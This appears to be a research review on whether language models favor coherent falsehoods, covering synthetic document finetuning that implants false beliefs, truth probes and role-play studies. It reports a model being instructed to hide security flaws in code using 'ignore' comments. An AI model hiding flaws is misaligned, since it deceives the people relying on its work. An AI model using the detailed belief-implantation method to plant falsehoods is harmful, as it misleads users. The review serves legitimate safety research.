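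Krestnikov also had models write out solutions to 500 problems, taking the most probable next token at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent correctly, against 35.6 percent for models trained on the false rule. Smaller models showed a similar difference of 10 to 15 points. This comparison again favors the truth when errors are random, because a model that copies frequencies and writes its most probable answer will be correct if the false answers split their half of the probability. Whatever the cause, users still get more correct answers from the models trained with random errors.

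### One consistent false rule

The preference for truth disappeared when all the errors followed one rule. On problems whose correct and false solutions were equally long, the truth's summed share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent across the four model sizes. In corpora where each problem appeared only once, half solved correctly and half by the false rule, the share was between 49.3 and 49.9 percent. The restriction to equal lengths matters because the false solutions were on average about half a token shorter, which made them slightly easier to predict. Without it, the smallest models seemed to prefer the false solutions, with a pair accuracy of 43.5 percent.

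Other models gave similar results. A 420-million-parameter model with a newer design, based on Alibaba's Qwen3, had a pair accuracy of 50.6 percent. Krestnikov then trained a model of about a billion parameters mostly on educational web pages, with contradictory mathematics making up 8 percent of the corpus. That model's pair accuracy was 46.7 percent in a single run. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer.

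The models may have done as well as should be expected. A reader who knew no mathematics and had only this corpus would find two consistent, equally frequent systems with no outside evidence for either, and could reasonably give them even odds. If the errors were random instead, the same reader could notice that half of the solutions followed one pattern while the rest followed none, and might suspect that the pattern was right, since independent mistakes tend to differ from one another.

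### When the model can predict which falsehood will appear

A consistent rule differs from random errors in more than its predictability. For example, it usually changes about three steps of a solution, whereas a random error changes one. A more direct test of predictability keeps several false answers possible but varies whether the model can learn which one will appear. The model has to spread its probability over all of them if the choice is random, but can concentrate it on one if the choice follows a pattern.

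In models with 474 million parameters, making the choice learnable lowered the truth's summed share from 54.9 to 43.4 percent. This is better evidence for an effect of consistency than the original jump from one false rule to two, because the summed share doesn't rise merely because the false alternatives are divided. It also comes closest to showing a preference for coherent falsehood, since 43.4 percent is below the neutral score.

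Two things count against that reading. First, the truth still beat the false answer that fit the pattern in 65.1 percent of direct comparisons, so some of the probability given to false answers seems to have gone to the other ones, much as it does in small models. Second, Krestnikov has not resolved why the share fell below 50 percent, and the two corpora differed in more than whether the choice was learnable. He reports the shift as a measurement and treats compression as one possible interpretation.

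In these experiments, coherence removed a disadvantage of false answers but did not make the models prefer them to correct ones. The models gave random errors less probability than their frequency warranted, but gave errors that followed a single rule about as much as theirs warranted.

### The effect of frequency

When the false system is as regular as the true one, their relative frequency determines which one the model favors. Krestnikov tested this by training the smallest model on corpora where each problem appears once, varying the proportions of the two systems.

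| Correct solutions | Solutions by the false rule | Pairs won by the false system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 70% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 90.4% |

Pair accuracy records only which solution the model assigns the higher probability, so these figures do not mean that the model was 90 percent confident in the false rule. A model that perfectly copied a 40/60 split would prefer the false solution in every pair. The 72.2 percent figure shows a small model following the majority imperfectly, and is not evidence that coherence multiplied the effect of frequency.

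With random errors, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability in 59.9 percent of pairs, even when only a tenth of the solutions were correct. Krestnikov first reported 67 percent and concluded that compressibility can override frequency. He no longer takes the result as evidence of a preference. If the incorrect 90 percent were spread evenly over ten answers, each would have a probability of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the correct answer, so a model that copied frequencies would again rate the correct answer higher in every pair.

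The false system supplied at least half of the solutions in all of these corpora. Many real crank literatures are heavily outnumbered by accurate text, and the experiments did not test whether coherence can make up for being in the minority.

### A false rule that meets a check

A single consistent falsehood generally competes well with the truth, but one group of experiments is an exception. Krestnikov added a check to each solution, such as putting the answer to an equation back into the equation. A model that learns the false rule for brackets would turn 3(*x* + 2) = 12 into 3*x* + 2 = 12 and get *x* = 10/3. Putting this value back and calculating correctly gives 16 instead of 12, a discrepancy of 4. For 5(*x* + 4) = 30, the discrepancy is 16. Correct solutions always leave a discrepancy of zero, which is much easier to predict.

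With such checks, the smallest model favored the correct solution in 70.9 percent of pairs, compared with 47.2 percent when the false rule came without checks. When Krestnikov kept the same types of task but cut off the check, the figure was 44.3 percent, so the check itself caused the increase. Its effect depended on how clearly it exposed the error. The smallest model favored the correct solution in 95.8 percent of pairs when the check reversed a chain of arithmetic, but in only 34.8 percent when the check used a tangent line to predict a nearby value, an approximation that is slightly off even for correct solutions.

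The false rule is consistent as long as every relevant calculation follows it. The check adds a calculation that does not follow the rule, so the false solutions need an extra number that the rule for brackets does not supply. Similarly, a false account can survive until somebody compares it with an independent record. Still, the model may only have found the discrepancies hard to predict. A stronger model could in principle learn to predict them too, since in the example above the discrepancy is always the second number in the bracket times one less than the number in front of the bracket.

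Pair accuracy with checks fell to 64.2 percent at 12 million parameters and 60.5 percent at 86 million. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov interpreted this decline as a sign that larger models absorb coherent falsehoods more easily. Krestnikov has since dropped that interpretation because the gap between pair accuracy and the summed share shrinks as models grow, which alone could produce the decline.

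### Wikipedia with the names changed

To test ordinary language, Krestnikov made altered copies of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing the names of people, places and organisations, and other items such as numbers. One method replaced each with a random item of the same type. The other used a fixed mapping throughout the corpus, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The second method produces something close to the alternative systems that philosophers imagined. In the altered text, the capital of Japan is still Tokyo, but Tokyo has the history of Paris. Krestnikov then used models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text to compare the two versions of 2,000 new paragraphs.

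With the fixed mapping, the models favored the original paragraph in 48.7 percent of pairs at the smallest size and 45.9 percent at the largest. As with the false rule in mathematics, truth had no advantage. The slight shortfall from 50 percent is hard to interpret because the replacement names could differ from the originals in length or predictability.

With random replacement, the models chose the original about 70 percent of the time. Krestnikov first presented this as the same contrast he had found in mathematics but now reports the figure without interpreting it. Each altered paragraph is improbable because so many are possible, so a model that copied frequencies would choose the original almost every time.

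He tried to apply the summed share to paragraphs with a single name, where he could list every possible replacement (2,764 on average). As a control, he trained models on unaltered Wikipedia text. These models should have given the true name nearly all of the probability, but they gave it between 1.7 and 5.6 percent. The small probabilities on thousands of wrong names added up to far more than the probability on the right one, so the measure could not show what models trained on random replacements preferred.

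The same control worked better for the fixed mapping, where each paragraph has only one false version. Models trained on unaltered text gave the true name a share of about 70 percent, while those trained on the mixed corpus gave it 52.4 percent on average. The consistent substitutes therefore removed most of the preference these models would otherwise have had, but this comparison is based on only 25 paragraphs in which the two names were equally long.

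### Limits of scale and domain

The clearest results come from models with 86 million parameters, trained on a few thousand problems. Krestnikov's larger runs, with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, completed less than half of one pass through their training corpus. The summed share also depends on the model's design, so its exact value may not apply to other kinds of model. Commercial models are far larger and are trained on far more varied text, where the same arithmetic appears in recipes, invoices and working computer programs. That text would contradict a false rule for brackets far more often than Krestnikov's corpora do.

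Mathematics also makes coherence unusually simple, because a single rule generates all the false answers and a model that has learned the rule can apply it to new problems. The claims in a conspiracy canon or an invented legal system fit together through a shared story, common terms and mutual citation, and one often can't derive the next claim from the previous ones. When Krestnikov tried to extend the contrast to Wikipedia, only the results for consistent errors were interpretable. His models also began with no knowledge of the world, whereas a finished commercial model already has many beliefs that a new false system would have to displace.

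## A false world described in 40,000 documents

Researchers can train a finished chatbot to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, even though it was originally trained on many recipes that use about 350°F. The documents they use share a detailed story, as do the pages about the market fire of 1742.

### From one description to a corpus

The method is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which later studies adapted from the procedure Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) developed in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. It starts with a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. In the world of the cake claim, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. The description also gives background, reasons and consequences, so that the claim looks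 like part of an established practice.

A language model condenses this description into a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and generates specific document ideas for each kind. It then writes the documents and revises them to make them more realistic and more consistent with the description.

Slocum and colleagues used this procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for about $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, because models trained without these precautions tended to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. The training is ordinary next-token prediction, so the model only gets better at predicting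 text in which bakers set their ovens to 450°F.

The 40,000 documents are very weak evidence, because they are all based on one description whose author made the claim up. A reader who knew this would have no reason to change her mind about cakes.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models came to believe a wide range of false claims after such training, though not the most implausible ones. They also used SDF to teach models about real events from after the models' original training data ended. The synthetic documents worked about as well as real web documents, and sometimes better. Real coverage usually draws on more than one witness, so we would expect this result if independent sources carry no extra weight in training. But synthetic documents also stay on topic more than most web pages do, which may have offset a real advantage of independent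 sources.

Researchers mostly use SDF to set up safety tests, and Anthropic also uses it, with documents that reflect its written principles, in training Claude.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by three criteria: generality (using the claim in other contexts), robustness (keeping to it under pressure) and an internal representation like that of real knowledge.

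They test generality in three ways. The first is a practical task, such as the code for the smart oven. The second is a question about a consequence of the claim that does not mention the claim, such as what heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The third is a rough calculation several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model classifies each answer as fitting the false world or the real one, and the researchers leave out ambiguous answers.

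To test robustness, they tell the model that its recent training contained something false and ask it to answer from common sense. They also ask it to find the error in a text that repeats the false claim, and they have another model argue against the claim over four turns.

They applied these tests to 24 claims in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Claims | Example | Result of SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
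| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the Syrian uprising of December 2024 | The model accepted and defended the claims, though it had found many of them likely from the start |
| Events before that date | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | The model accepted and defended the claims |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The model accepted the claims and mostly defended them |
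| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Results varied, and the model often dropped the claims under scrutiny |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious class. Outside that class, SDF usually produced beliefs that met the first two criteria. The models used the claims in programming and planning tasks very different from the training documents, and in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the synthetic documents were in English. On the third criterion, truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, but a stricter kind of probe could still distinguish all but the most plausible claims from real knowledge.

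In debates, the models often defended a claim with other details from its universe context. One model had been taught that Kansas voters narrowly approved the abortion amendment, which they actually rejected. Its opponent objected that such a close vote could hardly have changed the law immediately. The model replied that high turnout in rural counties had offset opposition in the suburbs, and that supporters had campaigned for "reasonable restrictions" rather than a total ban. Both details came from the invented universe context, so they are not evidence that the amendment passed, but they gave the model an answer to the objection. A coherent story may therefore help a model defend a false claim even if the coherence did nothing to make the model accept the claim in the first place.

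Longer reasoning did not help much. The researchers told Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, to look for contradictions, and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. Across the claims they tested, the model changed its position while reasoning at most about a tenth of the time.

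The models also kept their claims when the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted them, often replying that the matter needed a more nuanced view. Belief did fall substantially when a web search gave the model a full and accurate account of the subject. However, a false account presented the same way had a similarly strong effect on the original, untrained model. The correction therefore probably worked because models tend to accept search results, rather than because they recognised the truth.

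To test whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the claims, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also asked it to examine its own reasoning. It also tended to drop the pretence when a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those situations, the SDF models kept to the subtle claims and the claims about past events much more often than the untrained model did.

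Training on a coherent corpus does not guarantee that the model's beliefs become coherent. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* measured how an implanted claim affected other beliefs in two small models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same also shifted. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related beliefs did not always shift by much.

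### Prompts and direct edits

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other ways of giving a model a false claim. The first was a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, a knowledge editing method that changes a model's weights directly. It finds a layer that links a subject to a fact, such as cakes to 350°F, and alters that layer to link cakes to 450°F instead.

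The prompted models used the claims about as widely as the SDF models did, but often abandoned them under pressure. In the debate about Kansas, the prompted model eventually conceded that its account didn't make sense. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything. It often changed one aspect or consequence of a claim and left the rest unchanged.

SDF surrounded each claim with supporting ones, but the other methods also received much of this supporting material. The researchers split each universe context into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit on all of them. They also tried pasting the complete description into the prompt, which worked less well than the persuasive prompts. The same coherent story succeeded as training text and did worse in other forms, so the supporting claims alone do not explain why SDF worked.

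AlphaEdit also has a technical problem with stories. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect it with the other edits. In a longer sentence, the internal representation that AlphaEdit changes contains information about everything before it, so the edit is imprecise. Rewording each claim in more ways did not consistently improve the results. The comparison shows that training on documents is an effective way to implant a story, but not how much of the method's success comes from the story's coherence.

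### Which features of the documents matter

A more informative test keeps the method the same and changes the documents. Slocum and colleagues started with a set of poor documents. Some contradicted the universe context, many referred to the claim only vaguely, and some contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude make several separate revisions of this original set, each focused on a different feature.

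Making the documents more consistent with the universe context or making them support the claim more clearly and directly substantially increased belief. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing or removing credible people and institutions had no effect, as the earlier comparison of source cues showed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, mainly one that gives the model full technical descriptions of both the false and the true world. That revision changed far more than a few names and often made the text more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

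The model typically began to believe the claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used more than a million times as many tokens. With 10,000 documents, the model asserted most of the subtle claims and the claims about past events. Its belief in the egregious claims kept increasing with more documents, up to the full 40,000.

To study diversity, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the universe context. When asked directly, models trained on the paraphrases asserted the claim about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to use it in practical tasks, in questions about consequences, and in rough calculations. Varied documents also did better than plain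 explanatory passages with the same total number of tokens.

The number of different documents also mattered for less plausible claims. Another experiment kept the amount of training fixed but used either 40,000 documents once or a smaller set many times. For the more plausible claims, the smaller set worked just as well. One egregious claim was that code reviewers routinely skip anything below an "ignore" comment. Belief in it was 80 percent when the model saw 40,000 documents once, but 50 percent when it saw 2,000 documents about twenty times each.

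### Consistency or repetition?

Making documents more consistent with a false claim usually also means stating the claim more often, so the effect of consistency may not be direct evidence that models give weight to coherence. Suppose that each of the 40,000 documents gives one baking temperature, and that a fifth of them mistakenly give the true one, 350°F, instead of the false one. Correcting these mistakes makes the corpus more coherent, but it also raises the number of documents with the false temperature from 32,000 to 40,000 and removes every mention of the true one.

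Such a change in frequency can have a large effect by itself. Krestnikov's false rule won more paired comparisons as its share of the solutions grew, although it was equally coherent in every corpus. Direct reinforcement is even harder to separate from repetition, because a document that supports a claim more clearly usually states it more clearly or more often.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revising their documents greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they discovered that, because of a programming error, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts were sometimes inconsistent. After they fixed the error, revision brought only a modest benefit. Contradictions between documents evidently reduce belief, but this result doesn't show that mutual support increases it.

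The diversity experiment controls for repetition better because it kept the number of documents the same. A paraphrase of the universe context probably mentions 450°F at least as often as a bakery's safety notice does. If so, more frequent repetition does not explain the wider use of the claim after training on varied documents.

But variety is also different from coherence. Slocum and colleagues suggest that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its existing knowledge. A simpler explanation is that they cover more situations. If the corpus contains a safety notice, an oven manual and an equipment budget that are all based on 450°F, then a test question about bakery safety resembles something the model has seen. The model can answer from the nearest example without registering that the documents support one another.

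The comparison that defines overweighting would separate these explanations. It uses two corpora that repeat a claim equally often. In one, the documents would explain each other's claims, saying that frozen butter needs high heat, that the heat wears out ovens, and that bakeries therefore budget for new ones. In the other, the same kinds of document would mention the temperature alongside unconnected facts about baking. Neither group of researchers made this comparison.

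Slocum and colleagues also describe their claims as isolated beliefs and leave larger, interconnected belief systems to later work. Each claim came with a detailed story, but the story about cakes wasn't connected to the one about Kansas. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that has accepted several parts of a false system accepts the next part more easily.

### Documents that carry a warning

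The original Llama model rated the documents about most of the claims as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed the false parts, and another version identified the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

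These notices weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the one about cakes, but made little or no difference to belief in the more plausible classes of claims. The model could easily identify such documents as false if asked. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it did and learned the claim anyway.

Teaching the model in detail how SDF works didn't make it resist the false claims either. The researchers trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining the technique before implanting the claims, and the model accepted the claims as readily as before.

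An instruction to pretend worked much better. The training texts were conversations instead of documents, and each began with an instruction saying that a set of facts was false but that the model must act as if it were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer held the claim. The same instruction at the top of a document prevented belief in egregious claims but did not reliably prevent belief in others. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers. This would explain the result, but they did not test it directly.

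A reader who takes the warnings seriously has no reason to become more confident that Roman concrete absorbs methane. The models did become more confident, so they gave these documents too much weight. Coherence may not be the reason, because the documents with warnings repeat the claim as often as those without, and repetition alone could have raised the models' confidence.

### Claims that stay brittle

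In Wang's strictest test, the model compares descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side and chooses which is more likely to be real. Scores were lower for each less plausible class of claim. After training on a false inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the correct inverse square law when the two were presented together.

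A model can act on a claim that it rejects when asked to judge it. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the claim about "ignore" comments and instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes put such comments in its code, although it scored close to zero on the side-by-side test. If belief requires assertion, use and defence, these are partial beliefs at most.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly reports that SDF sometimes fails to implant a belief, and that it fails more often when the claim is implausible.

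Slocum and colleagues found a strong link between prior plausibility and success (an *r*² near 0.6 on most tests), but its strength depends on how one measures plausibility. They used the probability that the original model assigned to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. A simpler method, asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, predicted the results much less well. All 24 claims had a coherent corpus of the same size, so we cannot tell from these figures what coherence adds.

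The cake claim shows that the classes are rough. The researchers sorted the claims by rules of thumb, and some of the claims they called egregious were much easier to implant than others. A wrong baking temperature contradicts many recipes but few other facts. An inverse cube law of gravity would change the orbit of every planet, so a model trained on some physics has many more chances to detect the error. This may be one reason why the cake claim survived long reasoning in Qwen3-32B while the gravity claim failed in a direct comparison, although the two results come from different models and tests.

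Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Belief was also strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested. They trained it on conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train it on plain documents. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a later model that knows more about the world or its own training might behave differently.

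### A claim stated in one sentence

If a model needed a web of supporting documents to believe a claim, it should not adopt one that it has met in only a single sentence. Sutradhar and Roger came close to testing this, although their aim was to avoid a separate training run for every claim. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model on documents about many false claims. Each document follows a prompt that states its claim in a marked field. The researchers then put a new claim in that field, one the model has seen no documents about, and test whether the model treats it as its own knowledge.

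A response counts as showing belief only if the model acts on the claim and does not name the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on documents about 100 claims and to 0.86 with 10,000 claims. Each tenfold increase in the number of claims raised the rate by roughly the same amount.

Part of the increase comes from how the researchers define belief. In a separate test with 40 training claims and 500 documents for each, the share of responses that acted on a new claim rose from 30 to 57 percent, and the share that did so without naming the prompt rose from 8 to 32 percent. Training thus made the model more likely to use the claims and less likely to mention their source when it did. The researchers later rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming the prompt, which raised the belief rate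 further. They warn that this may only have taught it not to mention the source.

Adding documents about the same claims raised the belief rate only slightly after the first 100 per claim. With 40 training claims, the rate was 21 percent with one document per claim, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500. The models trained on 500 documents per claim, or 20,000 in total, had half the belief rate of models trained on 10,000 documents about 100 claims. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test claims, but it suggests that the variety of claims mattered more than the amount of text. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to treat whatever appears in the marked field as true.

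The model had no documents about the new claim, so it made up the supporting details. In two answers, one about debugging code and the other giving advice, it invented authorities for the claim and dismissed the true fact as outdated. In these answers, the coherent story resulted from accepting the claim and could not have caused the model to accept it. Still, the form of the claim mattered somewhat, since the models acted on false claims more often when the prompt presented them as a narrative.

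On questions about consequences and on rough calculations, the model came close to models that had undergone ordinary SDF on the same claim, at least for claims that did not concern recent events. But when a user twice said that reliable sources contradicted the claim, it retracted more often than the SDF models did. Each SDF model had trained on 10,000 documents about its claim, which gave it a ready-made story to defend the claim with. The SDF models had also learned the claim in training instead of reading it in a prompt. Either difference could explain why they retracted less often.

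## Fictional cities, drugs and words as models represent them

Like the 450°F cake, Hogwarts has plenty of coherent text behind it. The Harry Potter novels describe the school in consistent detail over thousands of pages, and fan sites repeat and extend the description. But when Sutradhar and Roger asked Qwen3-8B whether Hogwarts and 23 other famous things from fiction were real or fictional, it gave "real" an average probability of 0.2 percent. If coherence and repetition were enough to make a model believe a claim, that probability would have been much higher.

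A model might represent fiction differently from fact, or it might only have learned what to answer when asked. Truth probes can help distinguish these cases because they use the model's activations instead of its answers.

### How a truth probe works

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. To train a truth probe, researchers run statements they know to be true or false through the model and record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token of each statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested a simple probe that finds a direction from falsehood to truth by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

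Suppose an activation had only two numbers. In the examples below, the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones average (1, 1), so the truth direction is their difference, (3, 1). A statement's score is three times its first number, plus its second.

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India (true) | (3, 1) | 10 |
| Riga is in Latvia (true) | (5, 3) | 18 |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic (false) | (1, 2) | 5 |
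| Dharān is in Ecuador (false) | (1, 0) | 3 |

The point halfway between the two averages scores 9, so the probe classifies anything above 9 as true. A new statement with the activation (4, 1) would score 13 and count as true.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so some direction will separate almost any two small sets of statements by chance. Researchers therefore test probes on statements about other subjects. Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations of false statements along the truth direction, which made the model more likely to call them true. This suggests the model uses the direction when it judges a statement.

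### Statements that are neither true nor false

An ordinary truth probe classifies every statement as true or false. This doesn't suit "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names a city and a country that don't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third class. On their definition, a statement is true for a model if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough, false if it supports the opposite strongly enough, and neither true nor false if it supports neither strongly enough.

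They also question two common shortcuts. Researchers label statements true or false by what people know, but a model whose training data never mentioned the city of Bissau has no belief about whether it is in Congo. Researchers also usually record the model's activations only at the last token, which may be a full stop, although the model may already represent the statement's truth a few tokens earlier.

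Their method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", applies them to every token and combines the results. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. The three-way probe made fewer such mistakes and worked better on subjects it had not been trained on.

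The directions for truth and falsehood also spanned 1.93 out of a possible two dimensions, by the study's measure. They would lie on one line if falsehood were simply the absence of truth. A model can therefore represent a statement as lacking support without representing it as false.

However, every statement in the third class used invented names, so the "neither" signal may reflect unfamiliarity. Fiction is a harder case because it can be familiar and well supported by text. For example, "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is familiar to any model trained on text about the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and plenty of text supports it. If only textual support mattered, a model should represent the statement as true.

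### Fictional statements in the prompt

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added fiction to these three sets of statements. This split the "neither" class into statements familiar from stories and statements that no model should have seen before.

| Class | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India | Pentobarbital treats insomnia | A hoagy is an Italian sandwich |
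| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | Vancomycin does not treat lower respiratory infections | A decalogue is an astronomer |
| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | The Trump Virus treats Xenovirus Takis-B | A snozzberry is a type of berry |
| Invented | Norminsk is in Jamoates | Alumil treats reticers | A dostab is a scencer |

The researchers tested how easily a model gives up true beliefs when given other claims to accept. They placed 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt and then asked the model whether a true statement on the same subject was true, false or neither. They counted the true statements that the model accepted without the added text but rejected with it. The table shows the median across 21 models.

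| Statements placed in the prompt | True city statements rejected | True word statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of the true and false statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of the fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

Familiar fiction did much less damage than unfamiliar inventions, and fiction that was correct within its story did the least. On medicines, too, the invented statements generally did at least as much damage as the fictional ones. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models gave extra weight to claims backed by a coherent body of text. Perhaps a model that recognises Bikini Bottom can treat it as part of a cartoon, but has no similar way to classify the invented city Norminsk. The fictional statements were both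 familiar and coherent, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

The number of rejections also overstates how many beliefs the models lost. An answer of "neither" counted as a rejection, and a model might well choose it more often after reading 100 nonsensical sentences. Many of the rejected statements were ambiguous or obscure. One placed Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio, but not of Lima, Peru.

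Dies and colleagues then repeated the test with truth probes. They retrained each probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. The share stayed below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medicines and 8 percent for words. This version of the test changes only the probe. The model reads no new text and its activations stay the same, so the results don't show that models are more stable internally than in their answers.

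### Beliefs from past eras

Outdated science is another kind of coherent false text. Nineteenth-century physicists wrote sincerely and at length about an ether that carries light. A model trained on their writing can play a Victorian scientist convincingly, which raises the question of whether it represents the ether as real.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They then prompted or finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters, and measured the statements on a scale where the average false statement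 scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

Finetuning on 300 in-character answers made the model play the character well, but it raised the score of the character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements the character would have accepted that are still true today scored 0.86. When a user challenged it, the model defended the outdated beliefs 14 percent of the time and the true ones 65 percent.

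The figure of 0.43 implies that the outdated beliefs scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above ordinary falsehoods. This may be because many old books assert them, or because they sound plausible.

The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish what a character believed from what the character rejected. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite one). The model can therefore represent that people once believed a claim without representing the claim as true. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the figure shows only that the two properties are distinct, not that the model actively separates them.

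Open Character Training, a deeper form of training, did change the truth scores. It first trains the model to answer according to a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's accounts of itself. This raised the truth scores of outdated beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended those beliefs 62 percent of the time. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

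The largest shift came from finetuning on bad medical advice, which involved no character. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In Llama 3.3 70B, it raised truth scores by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the perpetrators. A claim's truth score can thus rise substantially without any corpus that supports the claim.

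Light role-play had a much weaker effect than SDF. But it used only 300 answers, which is far less text than SDF's 40,000 documents, so the comparison isn't a fair test of documents against conversations.

### Do truth probes measure truth?

True statements tend to be more probable as text than false ones, more widely believed, and more consistent with whatever surrounds them. A probe could pick up any of these properties instead of truth. This would be a serious problem for studying coherence, because a probe that measured how well a statement fits with the rest of what a model has read could not show whether the model distinguishes fit from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

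Marks and Tegmark anticipated the objection that truth probes might measure only how likely a text is. They built a control set of texts that make no factual claims and end in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. A probe that measured only probability should work on this set too. They also included sets of statements in which the more probable text tends to be false. For example, "The city of Surat is not located in" may well continue with "India", because the two names often occur together. These controls make it unlikely that truth probes measure only probability.

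The objection about context is harder to answer. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how the sentences before a statement affect its score. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. The statement to judge is that "June" is the correct answer.

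Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction. For one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average score of statements the premises supported rose from 0.50 to 0.78, and that of statements they contradicted fell to 0.24. But irrelevant premises moved the scores about 90 percent as much, and strings of random characters moved them slightly more than the real premises did. The researchers had trained this probe on statements without premises. When they trained it on statements with premises, irrelevant text had a little over half the effect of relevant text.

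Some sensitivity to context is desirable, since evidence should change how probable a statement is. Responding to random characters is an error, and it can make a small change in a probe's score hard to interpret when the surrounding text has changed too. Schouten and colleagues also found signs that a chat version of the OLMo model was more inclined than the base version to represent earlier assertions in the prompt as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment. If so, part of what looks like belief in a document may be a tendency to represent any preceding text as true.

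In defence of probes, the same study found that the probe's direction plays a part in the model's reasoning. When the researchers moved a premise away from truth along this direction, the probability of the conclusions it supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. Probe scores also help predict behaviour. In the role-play experiments, the model defended about 7 percent of the outdated beliefs scoring one standard deviation below average, and about 27 percent of those scoring one standard deviation above.

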